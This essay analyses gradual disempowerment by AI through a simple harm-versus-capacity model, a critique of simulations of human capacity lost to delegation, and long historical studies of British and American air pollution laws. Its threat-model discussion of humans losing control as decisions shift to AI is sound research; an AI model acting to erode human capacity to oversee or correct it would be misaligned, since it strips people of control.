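The idea that a harm can weaken its own correction has a simple mathematical form. Let H be the size of the harm, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Let society's capacity to respond be 1 − H, so that it shrinks as the harm grows. If pressure to act depends on both the harm and the capacity, then:

Pressure = H(1 − H)

When H is 0.1, pressure is only 0.09 because people have little to complain about, though they have plenty of capacity. Pressure peaks at 0.25 when H is 0.5, then falls back to 0.09 when H is 0.9, because people have much to complain about but little capacity.

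If action requires pressure of 0.2, it becomes possible when H reaches 0.28 and impossible again once H passes 0.72. If action requires 0.3, it never happens, even though the harm eventually becomes total. If people perceive only 70% of the harm, pressure peaks at 0.175, which is too low to meet even the lower threshold.

This result depends on the assumed formula. If complete harm would instead destroy only half of society's capacity, so that capacity is 1 − 0.5H, pressure keeps rising until the harm is complete. It passes the threshold of 0.3, which was unreachable under the original formula, when H is about 0.37. Society can lose its chance to act only if the harm can destroy more than half of its capacity to respond. Chronic air pollution probably did not come close to doing that, but it is disputed whether disempowerment would.

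The chance to act also lasts longer when H grows slowly. In the original version with a threshold of 0.2, it lasts about 22 years if H grows by 0.02 a year, but only four and a half if H grows by 0.1. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people can study a gradual danger as it develops and use powerful AI against it, so much of the work can wait. The model only partly supports this, because slow growth leaves more time but does not raise the peak. People who wait for better evidence may also use up the years in which they could have acted.

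In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy and society over decades. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and organisations' adoption of those products as separate stages, and expect limits on speed at each. They also expect people and organisations to remain in control, with more and more jobs consisting of controlling AI. If they are right, H might stay low while institutions adapted. AI's capabilities have grown quickly since the essay appeared, but organisations could still be slow to hand over decisions. Slow adoption would also make each step less noticeable.

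### Resistance before the harm arrives

The model also leaves out people who act on what they expect. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger grow but none that holds it back, and that they treat the public as onlookers. In practice, workers organise, political movements form and governments respond differently. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become strong enough to change how people develop or govern it.

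Anticipating harm can greatly increase the pressure for correction. Suppose the present harm is only 0.1, but people expect it to reach 0.5 and respond to that figure. They still have 90% of their capacity, so pressure is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. That exceeds both thresholds, including the one that pressure would never reach if people waited for the harm. Fear of disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

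The criticism is somewhat unfair to the two scenarios. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, though they expect AI surveillance and automated security forces to make both less effective. They also propose ways to strengthen human influence, which suggests they don't think the decline is inevitable.

Jedlička's historical examples show that people resist, but not that they succeed. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. They had leverage because studios still needed their scripts. Such strikes are good evidence that workers can obtain protection while employers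 depend on them, but they cannot show what would happen after that dependence ended.

Differences between countries might help as well. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so disempowerment need not happen everywhere at once. A country that kept people in charge could be an example to others. But Kulveit and colleagues worry that if such countries forgo economic gains, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence.

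Jedlička concedes that past success in correcting dangerous technologies may reflect survivorship bias, and that the gradual scenarios could unfold for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them. It is unclear whether the unrest would come early enough to matter.

### What a simulation adds

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to put dates on the loss of capacity. The paper imagines governments that use AGI to allocate resources. The AGI systems draw attention to vivid crises, governments neglect prevention, and officials who no longer make difficult decisions gradually lose the ability to make them. Human capacity, C, changes each year as follows:

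Next year's C = C × (1 − δD − αU)

D is the share of decisions delegated to AGI. U is 1 if human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the annual loss of human capacity from full delegation, at 0.08 and α, the annual loss from disuse, at 0.09. If AGI makes every decision and human capacity goes unused, that capacity falls by 17% a year. More than half is gone after four years, and about 6% remains after 15.

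In the main simulation, capacity falls below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. This takes 40 to 50 years at the slowest rates of loss Sahoo tried and 8 to 12 at the fastest. Common safeguards, such as official registers for challenging AI decisions, delay the fall by 5 to 10 years but don't prevent it. Every version reaches the same endpoint, which Sahoo treats as a sign that the result is robust.

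The equation largely guarantees that endpoint. The number in brackets can never exceed 1, so capacity can never grow, and different values of δ and α change only how fast it falls. Sahoo says that institutions with high initial capacity can keep delegation under control, but in this equation their capacity holds steady only if they delegate nothing. The equation also cannot produce the recovery that the paper's chart of possible remedies shows under the most ambitious reforms.

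The evidence behind the numbers is also weak. Sahoo cites a 1989 work for the annual loss from delegation and says it tracked the privatisation of British prisons, but the first privately run prison in Britain opened in 1992. A case study of the US budget reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages imply a total budget of about $175 billion, but the government spent trillions. Even if the figures were correct, a change in one country's budget would not show how delegating decisions to AGI affects officials.

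Capacity does not fall to zero if the equation includes a constant yearly gain. Suppose a government restores 0.05 of its original capacity each year through training and recruitment, even under full delegation and disuse. Capacity then settles where the annual loss equals the annual gain, at 0.05 / 0.17, or about 29% of its original level. If the government restores 0.1 a year, capacity settles at about 59%. Either level might still be too low to reverse a bad decision. Sahoo's main proposal, a constitutionally protected budget for long-term prevention that crises cannot drain, would in effect add this gain, but it would have to be in place while people still had the influence to demand it.

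## Historical cases of air regulation in Britain and the United States

Air pollution did not take away people's political influence, yet Britain took more than a century to control smoke that everyone could see, and the United States had no strong national law until 1970. Deadly smogs preceded action in both countries, but historians disagree about how much they contributed to it.

### A century of visible smoke in Britain

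By the last decades of the nineteenth century, bronchitis was the most common cause of death in England, killing between 50,000 and 70,000 people a year, according to Mosley's *Clearing the air*. Smoke was one of the causes, as people had long suspected. In 1854, Charles Dickens blamed soot for deaths from lung disease. Researchers of the period found that the very young and the old were most at risk, particularly in the working-class districts of industrial cities.

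Parliament passed several laws against smoke, including the Public Health Act of 1875 and another act in 1926, but all had serious gaps. Factories had to use only the "best practicable means" of reducing smoke, which in practice meant whatever equipment their owners thought they could afford. Fines were very low. Home fires were exempt, although they produced more than half the smoke in city air. *The Great London Smog of 1952*, by Farran, adds that officials in London had to prove that smoke was black, and that manufacturers often defended themselves by blaming household chimneys. This was an early form of the "many hands" problem, since no single chimney made much difference to the air.

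Few people pressed for stricter laws. People saw smoke as a sign that the mills were working, and the open fire was the centre of family life. Coal was also cheap. The Simon Report on domestic fuel found in 1946 that heating a room continuously with coal cost about half as much as with gas or electricity. Most families rented their homes, and most landlords would not pay to replace the fireplaces. Householders were both victims and polluters, and politicians expected to win few votes by interfering with their fires.

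Doctors, engineers and lawyers campaigned against smoke throughout this period, starting with a Manchester association in 1842. They argued that smoke was wasted fuel and a danger to health, and by the 1930s many businesses had switched to gas or electricity. The campaigners had much less success with households. In 1936 Charles Gandy, the chairman of the National Smoke Abatement Society, proposed smokeless zones, in which people could burn only smokeless fuel, but Parliament did not adopt the idea nationally for another twenty years. In Kingdon's terms, the campaigners had a policy ready and were waiting for a policy window.

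Victorian smoke met both conditions in premise 2, because it was visible and broadly traceable. It persisted because correction failed at the later steps of mobilising people and making effective rules. Making a gradual AI harm visible might likewise achieve little if most people benefit from what causes it.

### The Great Smog and the Clean Air Act of 1956

From 5 to 9 December 1952, cold, still weather trapped London's smoke near the ground. The government had recently let people buy a cheap and very dirty grade of coal without ration coupons, which made the smog worse, according to Thorsheim in *The truth about London's killer fog*. About 945 Londoners died in the week before the smog, a normal number for winter. In the week of the smog 2,484 died, and 1,523 died the week after. Officials estimated that the smog killed about 4,000 people, but more recent research suggests about 12,000.

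Londoners did not immediately recognise the Great Smog as a health disaster. Newspapers at first mainly covered transport, crime and cancelled sport, and the first estimate of the deaths came several weeks later. The smog became a focusing event partly because officials already counted deaths every week, and without those figures people might have remembered it as an unusually disruptive fog.

The government initially treated the smog as a natural disaster that nobody could have prevented. The health minister, Iain Macleod, complained that people talked as if London had never had fog before. In May 1953 Norman Dodds, a member of Parliament, criticised the government's apathy and asked why there had been no public inquiry. Ministers gave way in July and appointed a committee under the industrialist Sir Hugh Beaver. That November Harold Macmillan, then housing minister, wrote in a memorandum,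 "We cannot do very much, but we can seem to be very busy".

Beaver's committee looked beyond the smog and concluded in its final report, in 1954, that home fires played a major part in deaths from respiratory disease "year in and year out". It also compared death rates from bronchitis in 1951, which were 107.9 per 100,000 people in England, 5.5 in Norway, 5.0 in Sweden and 2.2 in Denmark.

With about 41 million people in England, that rate implies roughly 44,000 bronchitis deaths a year. Smoke cannot have caused all of them, and the countries may have differed in tobacco use and in how doctors recorded deaths. But if smoke caused only 28% of them, bronchitis from smoke killed more people every year than the Great Smog did, even if the smog killed 12,000. This supports Thorsheim's view that chronic exposure killed thousands more people each year than acute episodes did, though few people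 noticed at the time.

Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative member of Parliament, then introduced a private bill to stop the government from shelving the report. The National Smoke Abatement Society helped draft the bill. Nabarro's side withdrew it when the government promised one of its own. The government's bill, which Farran describes as somewhat weaker, became the Clean Air Act in July 1956.

The Act allowed local authorities to create smoke control areas, where households could burn only approved fuels. Central government paid 40% of the cost of converting a fireplace, and the local authority and the householder paid 30% each. The Act also banned dark smoke from chimneys, with several exceptions, and gave industry up to seven years to comply. It did not cover sulphur or diesel fumes, and it did not set an *ambient standard*, a legal limit on the level of a pollutant in the air from all sources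 combined.

The Great Smog was very probably one reason for the Act. Campaigners had made little progress against home fires in a century, yet Parliament passed the Act within four years of the smog. But the government could have responded without reducing everyday smoke. Macmillan had suggested that ministers could win popularity by handing out masks and issuing warnings. The Act dealt with everyday smoke because campaigners had already designed a remedy, Beaver's committee had evidence of the yearly deaths, and Nabarro's bill made it hard for ministers to delay.

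### Slow progress after the Act

Beaver's committee expected to clear the worst districts of smoke in 10 to 15 years. But the Act allowed, but did not require, local authorities to create smoke control areas. In 1959 the government asked about 325 authorities in the most polluted districts to draw up programmes. By 1970 only 12 had completed them.

Another smog in December 1962 caused about 700 extra deaths in London, and *The Times* and the BBC criticised the slow progress. In 1968 Parliament passed a second Clean Air Act, which required reluctant authorities to submit programmes. The smog may have contributed to the new law, but it came more than five years earlier, and by 1968 officials could also see that the first Act was not working well.

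Mosley describes several practical obstacles:

- **Cost.** The average conversion cost £70 per home by 1970, compared with Beaver's estimate of £10, partly because the grants had come to cover gas and electric appliances. Officials also had to visit each home at least twice.
- **Fuel.** Many households burned coke, a by-product of making gas from coal. When Britain switched to natural gas from the North Sea, coke became scarce, and some authorities had to suspend their smoke control orders.
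- **Coal mining.** Miners received coal as part of their pay, and mining towns resented rules against burning it.

London finished its programme in 1980 and Greater Manchester in 1990. London had suffered the worst smogs, but it was also richer than many northern towns and had no miners to persuade, so the smogs may not be the reason it finished sooner. In 1980 researchers at the University of Manchester concluded that coal smoke no longer had a significant effect on deaths from respiratory disease. The Act contributed to this, but so did natural gas and, in the northern coalfields, the closure of the mines.

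Ministers also played down the remaining danger. The historian Virginia Berridge found evidence of this in cabinet papers from the late 1950s, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Fear of political embarrassment led to government cover up* (2002). In 1957 the Medical Research Council planned to announce that air pollution might cause up to 30% of lung cancers. A cabinet committee feared embarrassment and asked the council to reconsider. The published statement called the role of pollution "relatively minor" compared with that of smoking.

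Three years later, a committee of the Royal College of Physicians decided to prioritize a separate report on smoking, partly because people could avoid cigarettes but not polluted air. Smoking causes far more lung cancer than air pollution does, so this decision may well have saved lives. But the reasoning put a diffuse harm at a disadvantage, even though that harm most needed a government response because individuals could do nothing about it. The decision also shows that passing a law does not guarantee continued official interest in the harm.

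### Smoke and smog in American cities

American cities regulated smoke long before the federal government did. Chicago and Cincinnati passed the first laws in 1881, and by 1912, 23 of the 28 cities with more than 200,000 people had smoke laws. Layzer and Rinfret (2019) judge in *The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution* that these laws achieved little.

Later smoke laws seem to have worked better. By 1946, St. Louis, Pittsburgh and Cincinnati required people to burn cleaner coal or to use mechanical stokers, which feed a furnace automatically. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, reports that the hours of thick smoke in St. Louis fell by 83.5% from one year to the next, and that about half as much soot fell on Cincinnati in the first eight years of its law. Cities were also switching to oil and gas, which explains part of the improvement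 over the period. But switching usually takes years, so it is unlikely to explain most of the sudden fall in St. Louis. The weather may also have helped there.

Los Angeles is the clearest example of a city that acted on air pollution without a mass-death event. In September 1943, fumes downtown made thousands of people's eyes sting. Residents had complained about the smell of a wartime industrial plant, and the city later restricted oil refineries and backyard incinerators. It began a broader programme in 1947, but the smog continued. In 1951 Arie Haagen-Smit, a scientist at the California Institute of Technology, found that invisible car exhaust did more damage than smoke, according to *Protecting the Environment* (1981), a history by the federal Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations. California passed a law on car emissions in 1959 and required control devices on new cars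 in the early 1960s.

This smog was chronic, it came from many sources, and its cause was invisible. Californians still corrected part of it, so a disaster is not always necessary. But they could see the haze and feel it in their eyes, which gave them a reason to pay scientists to look for the cause. People whose judgement is slowly getting worse may feel nothing comparable. California also had the advantage of being able to place the duty on car manufacturers, most of which were in Michigan, whereas Manchester had to ask its own residents to give up their fires.

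### Federal laws before 1970

In October 1948, smog in the industrial town of Donora, Pennsylvania, killed 20 people and made almost 6,000 ill, or 43% of the population. Congress passed its first law on air pollution seven years later. Ahlers (2015), in *Origins of the Clean Air Act*, points out that a Senate report on the bill mentioned Donora and London, as well as the smog in Los Angeles. The disasters may therefore have helped to put air pollution on the agenda, but they did not produce a quick or a strong response. The main federal laws of the period were:

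- **1955:** Congress authorised $5 million a year for research, training and help to states and cities.
- **1963:** The Clean Air Act let the Department of Health, Education and Welfare publish advisory criteria for air quality and intervene if a state could not deal with its pollution.
- **1965:** Congress told the department to set emission standards for new cars. The first standards, for 1968 models, copied California's.
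- **1967:** The Air Quality Act required states to set standards for regions that the department would designate. By 1970 the department had designated fewer than a third of the planned regions, and no state had a complete set of standards for any pollutant.

It is easy to match disasters to laws too neatly. Layzer and Rinfret date a four-day smog that killed about 80 people in New York to November 1962 and say it led to the 1963 Act. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations dates what looks like the same smog to 1966 and links it to the 1967 Act. The later date is probably right, because New York had a well-known smog at Thanksgiving in 1966.

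The commission itself credits the 1963 Act mainly to lobbying by city governments and to Wilbur Cohen, an official who persuaded President Kennedy within two days to support federal enforcement. Cities wanted national rules partly so that they could clean up without losing factories to places with laxer rules.

Ahlers argues that Congress took most of the legal ideas in the 1970 law from these early acts, which makes that law look less like a sudden reaction. This is a persuasive account of the law's content, but it does not explain why the 1970 law was so much stricter than the one Congress had passed three years earlier.

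### The rise in public concern

The proportion of Americans who told pollsters that air pollution in their area was serious rose from 28% in 1965 to 48% in 1966, 53% in 1967, 55% in 1968 and 69% by 1970. Pollution did not suddenly get worse in the late 1960s, and some kinds were declining because cities had banned burning rubbish and households had stopped heating with coal. The rise probably reflects growing awareness, since pollsters asked people to compare their area with other parts of the country, and areas cannot all have become worse relative to each other.

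The public also came to see pollution as a more urgent problem. The share of poll respondents who named it among the most important domestic problems rose from 1% in May 1969 to 25% two years later.

In 1969, an offshore oil well leaked onto the beaches of Santa Barbara, California, and the polluted Cuyahoga River caught fire in Cleveland. Both accidents were widely reported and may have made people more worried about pollution in general, though neither had much to do with air. The share of people who called their local air pollution serious rose between 1965 and 1970, but the accidents cannot explain most of that rise, since about two-thirds of it had happened by 1968. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* (1962), which warned about pesticides, had already drawn attention to environmental damage, and Americans were also becoming richer and better educated.

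On 22 April 1970 an estimated 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day. Senator Gaylord Nelson had planned it as a national day of teaching about the environment, and a 25-year-old law student, Denis Hayes, organised it on a budget of $125,000. Layzer and Rinfret call Earth Day a focusing event. It attracted the kind of attention that a disaster might, though it does not fit Birkland's definition of the term, because its organisers announced it in advance and it harmed nobody. Campaigners can apparently attract such attention themselves, at least when many people are already worried. It is hard to tell how much Earth Day increased public concern rather than merely expressing it.

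### Rival explanations of the 1970 Act

Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 in December. It required the new Environmental Protection Agency to set national ambient standards that would protect public health, and required the states to plan how to meet them. Carmakers had to cut emissions from new cars by 90% by 1975. Citizens could sue polluters, or the agency itself if it failed to do its duty.

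In *The Clean Air Act of 1970*, Paul Rogers (1990), who had chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the bill, recalled that Congress acted because the 1967 law had failed and Earth Day had put members under pressure. On his account, the national standards and deadlines were a considered response to that failure. Rogers had an interest in presenting the law as carefully thought out, but the poor results of the 1967 law are a matter of record. Public concern explains well why Congress acted in 1970, but it explains the 90% cut in car emissions less well, because few voters had an opinion about the right percentage.

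The order of events suggests that competition between politicians made the 1970 Clean Air Act stricter. President Nixon sent Congress a bill in February, partly to get ahead of Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely opponent in the 1972 election. Muskie's bill, introduced in March, would mainly have improved the 1967 law. In May, a study group led by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader accused Muskie of being weak on air pollution. The House passed a strengthened version of Nixon's bill in June by 374 votes to 1. Muskie's subcommittee then wrote a much stricter bill, which the Senate passed by 73 votes to 0.

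Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian called this situation a "politicians' dilemma" in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985). In their theory, as Daniels, Follett and Davis explain in *The Making of the Clean Air Act*, Nixon and Muskie ended up with a stricter law than either wanted. If both had supported a moderate law, they could have shared the credit. But each could gain by offering voters a little more than the other, and neither could risk offering less. Tan's model of the race to build AI has a similar structure, but in that race competition makes everyone less safe.

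Archival research by Daniels and colleagues fits this account. They found that the idea of national standards came from Nixon's administration, not from Muskie. The political scientist Charles Jones observed that legislators in 1970 stopped asking what was feasible and tried to guess how much the public would demand. But competition could not have started the process, because neither main candidate said much about the environment in the 1968 presidential campaign, when voters showed less interest in it.

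Elliott and his co-authors also argued that some industries had wanted federal regulation to protect them from stricter and conflicting state laws. Good evidence from the years before 1970 supports this. By 1965 carmakers had decided that one federal standard would be easier to meet than 50 different state standards. Companies that burned coal softened their opposition to federal rules after north-eastern states began to tighten their own.

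Some people in the car industry had another reason to favour regulation. Johnson recounts in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, supported the 1970 Act because he thought customers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars. This is Olson's problem again, because each buyer would receive only a tiny share of the cleaner air. A rule for all manufacturers removes the risk that one making cleaner cars alone would lose sales.

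But according to the Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, companies lobbied hard in 1970 and failed to get the law they wanted, which instead demanded technology they did not yet have. Congress also let California keep stricter car standards, so the rules were not fully uniform. Industry's interests therefore help explain why car regulation became federal in 1965, but not why it became so demanding five years later.

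**Affluence and regional protection.** Johnston argues that people in the older industrial states had become rich enough to want cleaner air, and that those states were already regulating pollution when Congress stepped in. Those states worried that factories would move to the South and West, where land and labour were cheaper and most people did not yet see pollution as a problem. A federal minimum would make moving less attractive. Johnston therefore rejects the common view that Congress acted because the states had failed.

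Johnston uses a model of voting to show how such a minimum could win a majority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three states would choose standards of 20, 50 and 80, where a higher number is stricter. A federal minimum of 50 matches the middle state's choice and lets the strictest state keep its 80, so only the state at 20 has to change. The two stricter states also benefit because their factories have less to gain by leaving.

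The votes in Congress fit this theory badly. If the Act was a way for some regions to gain at the expense of others, members from the losing regions should have opposed it. Only one representative voted against the House bill, and no senator voted against the Senate bill. Johnston also relies heavily on a rule protecting air that was already clean, which Congress did not write into the Act until 1977. Protectionism may explain that amendment better than the original law. The theory's claim about affluence is more convincing because concern did rise during a long period of growth, although many other things also rose during that period.

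*Of Fables and Federalism* (Andreen 2012) disputes the claim that states were already succeeding. Sulphur dioxide pollution became much worse in the years before 1970, and although particle pollution fell, most of the improvement came from technical and economic changes rather than regulation. Andreen and Johnston may both be partly right, because their best evidence concerns different pollutants. Cities succeeded in reducing visible black smoke, while sulphur dioxide, which is invisible, increased.

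That contrast supports premise 2, though not completely, because people can evidently mobilise against an invisible pollutant once somebody has measured it and explained its effects. In 1965, New York City passed a five-year plan to reduce sulphur emissions. In Pennsylvania, a state commission chaired by a steel company official proposed a weak limit on sulphur dioxide, and people at public meetings in Pittsburgh and Philadelphia demanded a stricter one. The steelworkers' union supported them, even though its members' jobs depended on the industry.

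The evidence supports a combination of these explanations. Industry had already accepted some federal regulation, public concern put a stronger law on the agenda, and the rivalry between Nixon and Muskie probably determined how strict that law was.

### What the two histories cannot settle

Case histories can refute a claim that something always happens. Los Angeles shows that correction does not always need a mass-death event, and Donora shows that such an event does not always bring prompt national action. Case histories are much less useful for showing how much each cause contributed. Nobody can observe a Britain in which the Great Smog never happened. Campaigners there already had a remedy, and natural gas would have replaced much of the coal eventually, so the smoke might have cleared without the Great Smog, though perhaps decades later. In the United States, rising incomes, the accidents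 of 1969, Earth Day and the rivalry for the presidency came close together, so their effects on the one major air law are hard to separate.

Both countries also kept their elections, free press and death records, so their histories provide no evidence of what happens when a harm weakens the means of correcting it. The cases here exclude later American rules such as the 1997 fine-particle standard, which followed the Six Cities study of long-term exposure rather than a new disaster.

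With those limits, the evidence for each proposed driver is as follows.

| Proposed driver | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | Strong for the 1956 Act, which followed the Great Smog after a century of weak laws. Weaker for the 1968 Act. | Mixed. Donora preceded a modest law by seven years, and Los Angeles acted without mass deaths. |
| Campaigners | Strong. They devised smokeless zones and helped to draft Nabarro's bill, but had achieved little against home fires before 1952. | Strong. Earth Day and Nader's group put pressure on politicians in 1970. |
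| Science | Moderate. Death records revealed the toll of the smog, and Beaver's committee documented the yearly deaths. | Strong in California, where Haagen-Smit identified car exhaust as a cause. Less clear for the 1970 Act. |
| Cheaper clean fuel | Strong for the pace of change. The cost of alternatives protected the coal fire for decades, and natural gas later helped to replace it. | Moderate for smoke, which declined as cities moved to oil and gas. Weak for cars, because the 1970 Act demanded technology that did not yet exist. |
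| Income | Suggestive. London moved faster than poorer northern towns, but it also had worse smogs and no mines. | Moderate. Concern grew with affluence, but Johnston cannot separate income from other changes of the 1960s. |
| Industry interest | Mixed. Many firms adopted gas and electricity when it suited them, but industry also won exemptions and delays. | Strong for national car standards in 1965. Weak for the strictness of the 1970 Act. |
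| Competition between politicians | Limited. The pressure came from a member of the governing party. | Strong for the strictness of the 1970 Act, once the public was already concerned. |

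## Comparisons between places with similar air

Comparisons between places can help separate causes that changed together in the British and American histories. If two places have similar air and only one acts, the pollution itself cannot explain the difference. Comparisons can also include places that never acted, which a history of successful laws leaves out. The main risk is that the places differ in some other way that nobody has noticed.

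### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) examined why some American cities took up the problem of dirty air much later than others, or never did. Its main example was two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, East Chicago and Gary. According to Lukes's *Power* (2021), the cities had equally polluted air and similar populations, but East Chicago passed a pollution ordinance in 1949 and Gary did not until 1962.

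US Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Crenson found that US Steel seldom intervened in Gary's debate about pollution and did not need to. People expected the company to object, so for a long time nobody raised the issue. When campaigners did raise it, executives agreed that the pollution was terrible but took no position. One campaigner thought an open fight would have achieved more. The issue finally advanced largely because the state or federal government might step in, and even then the company influenced the ordinance without acting.

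Olson's theory of collective action cannot explain this contrast by itself. The benefits of clean air were spread just as thinly in East Chicago, yet people there got an ordinance. But Gary also had a strong party organisation and East Chicago did not, so comparing only two cities cannot show which difference mattered.

Crenson therefore compared 51 cities, using interviews with their political leaders. Air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power or kept quiet about pollution. Strong local parties also tended to hold the issue back, because they could not hand out clean air as a favour to particular supporters. But where industry was thought to be powerful, a strong party made the issue more likely to arise, apparently because the party could use it to gain influence with industry. Cities preoccupied with business development tended to ignore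 their air pollution.

These patterns were mostly weak. Lukes notes that the highest correlation was 0.61 and most were between 0.20 and 0.40. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here was at most 37% and usually between 4% and 16%. In a random sample of 51 cities, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and some of Crenson's may not have. The study makes its explanation plausible but does not rule out others.

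An ordinance doesn't guarantee clean air either. *Steel pollution still plagues Northwest Indiana* (Williams, 2026) reports that air and water pollution from steel production has affected the region's residents for more than a century.

### The pluralists' reply

Crenson was arguing against pluralists, political scientists who held that many groups shared power in American cities and who studied power by looking at who won open disputes. Their critics replied that the powerful could win by keeping disputes from starting, and called the result a "nondecision". Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, objected that this idea rested on unrealistic assumptions and needed data that researchers could rarely get. He added that even the available data would not show who held power.

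Two cases in Wolfinger's notes suggest that a reputation for power can mislead. In Seattle, a researcher asked people to name who ran the city and, from their answers, identified a group of big businessmen. Most of these men favoured a law to weaken unions but were afraid to say so in public, and the proposal lost. In a small town, members of the village board adopted measures that had enough support because they feared that rivals would otherwise stand against them in elections. Officials may anticipate voters' reactions as well as those of companies.

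Wolfinger also mentioned another scholar's suggestion that comparing places might reveal events that failed to happen in one of them. Crenson's study made such a comparison, and it answers part of the objection. East Chicago's ordinance is evidence that people in a steel city would accept controls if somebody proposed them, but it is weaker evidence about what Gary's residents wanted. Lukes argues that people would rather not be poisoned, provided that clean air doesn't put them out of work. Residents of a city with one dominant employer had more reason to worry about that than residents of a city with several, so some of the silence in Gary may have been a reluctant choice.

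Another objection is that US Steel may have been lucky rather than powerful. The political scientist Keith Dowding uses the term "systematic luck" when the structure of society gives groups what they want without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund (2005) reply in *Power and Luck* that companies do not gain their reputations by chance, and that unequal power sustains such a position. A diffuse harm goes unraised whether the cause is called luck or power, but the distinction matters to anyone looking for a remedy. Rules on lobbying would not have helped in Gary, because the company hardly lobbied. A government that relied on one AI company for jobs or tax revenue might hesitate as Gary did.

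Business influence sometimes favors clean air. Gonzalez (2005) argues in *The Politics of Air Pollution* that locally oriented economic elites have driven clean air policy.

### Why New Jersey overtook Ohio

Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, compared two states that had similar manufacturing output and were both among the ten most densely populated. Officials in both worried that strict rules would drive factories away. Both states border Pennsylvania, the site of the Donora smog. Donora is much closer to Ohio, but New Jersey created a state programme in 1954 and Ohio had no state agency until 1967. The disaster therefore cannot explain why New Jersey acted first, although people there did invoke it. "We want no more Donoras," one resident wrote to a newspaper in 1950.

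Ohio had been the pioneer, with substantial smoke inspection bureaus in Cleveland and Cincinnati from the early twentieth century and programmes in Columbus and Toledo by 1960. Szymanski argues that this early success held the state back. The city agencies understood furnaces and coal smoke but not industrial gases, and they had no authority over the suburbs to which factories were moving. But they had staff and established relationships with local industry, politicians did not want the trouble of replacing them, and federal grants to cities helped keep them going. Ohio acted in 1967 only because the federal government was threatening to set standards itself, and it placed its new state board on top of the city agencies.

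New Jersey had little to replace, since only about 35% of its people lived in cities of more than 100,000 in 1950, compared with 68% in Ohio. Its first state commission was weak. Outside organisations, including the state Chamber of Commerce and the manufacturers' association, proposed candidates for five of its nine seats. By 1958 the health department had never used its power to fine polluters. The commission's chief also ran a consulting firm, which in one lawsuit took fees from both the residents and the factory they were suing.

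But the commissioners were part-time volunteers with little stake in preserving the commission. Candidates for governor argued about enforcement in 1961 and 1965. Legislators made inspections easier and raised the maximum fine in 1963, and in 1967 they replaced the commission with a division under a single official. State spending on air pollution grew from about $100,000 a year in the early 1960s to $6 million in 1971. One long-used measure of haze had its largest percentage improvement before the federal law of 1970 took effect.

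Szymanski's explanation is persuasive for Ohio, where the old agencies visibly got in the way. It is harder to say how much New Jersey gained from having none. The state was somewhat richer than Ohio, and many of its suburban voters breathed smoke from towns they had no say in, which gave candidates a reason to compete over the issue. Those pressures might have produced a strong agency anyway. Still, New Jersey acted on a chronic problem even though the fullest survey of its air had found no widespread health emergency. An agency that governments set up only for sudden AI accidents could become an obstacle to dealing with slow harms, as Ohio's old agencies did.

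### What happened when embassies published readings

Cities and states differ in many ways. A natural experiment narrows the comparison to one change that researchers did not arrange, such as a new air monitor.

In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began posting hourly readings from its own air monitor on Twitter. The State Department later put monitors at many other posts, with the fastest growth after 2015 (Cromar and Lazrak, *The Essential Role of Air Quality Monitoring at U.S. Embassies and Consulates*). Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*, studied more than 40 of these sites, in places where monitoring had been poor. They compared pollution trends in cities with and without an embassy monitor, using satellite estimates that also cover the years before the monitors arrived.

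The calculation subtracts the change in cities without a monitor from the change in similar cities that get one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine particles fall from 60 to 54 micrograms per cubic metre in cities that get a monitor, and from 60 to 57 in those that do not. The estimated effect of the monitors is then a fall of 3 micrograms rather than 6, because the other 3 would probably have happened without them. The actual estimate was a fall of roughly 2 to 4 micrograms. According to the University of Queensland, the researchers valued the health benefit for the median city at A$171 million a year.

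That is a large effect for one instrument, and it came without a disaster. The study is less informative about how the readings led to cleaner air. In an interview with Schoenberger about the study, Burke said that greater awareness had presumably prompted local officials to act. Diplomacy may have contributed too, since Tran's *Tracking Air Quality* describes the monitoring programme as a way to work with host governments and civil society. The estimate would be too high if the State Department tended to choose cities where concern about pollution was already growing.

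The State Department stopped publishing the readings in 2025. *U.S. embassy AQ data halt*, by the energy and clean air research centre CREA, says that in at least 13 countries the embassy monitors had been the only government-sponsored source of data good enough for regulators. Public knowledge of a chronic harm in those countries had come to depend on US funding. Another 71 countries, with nearly a billion people, do not monitor their air at all.

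### China's monitors and its change of policy

Chinese cities had measured pollution for years, but local officials handled the readings, and their careers depended partly on meeting environmental targets. From 2013 the central government installed monitors that sent it data automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), by Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu, examines the change. Cities switched over on different days, so the researchers ran 654 separate tests comparing reported pollution just before and just after each switch.

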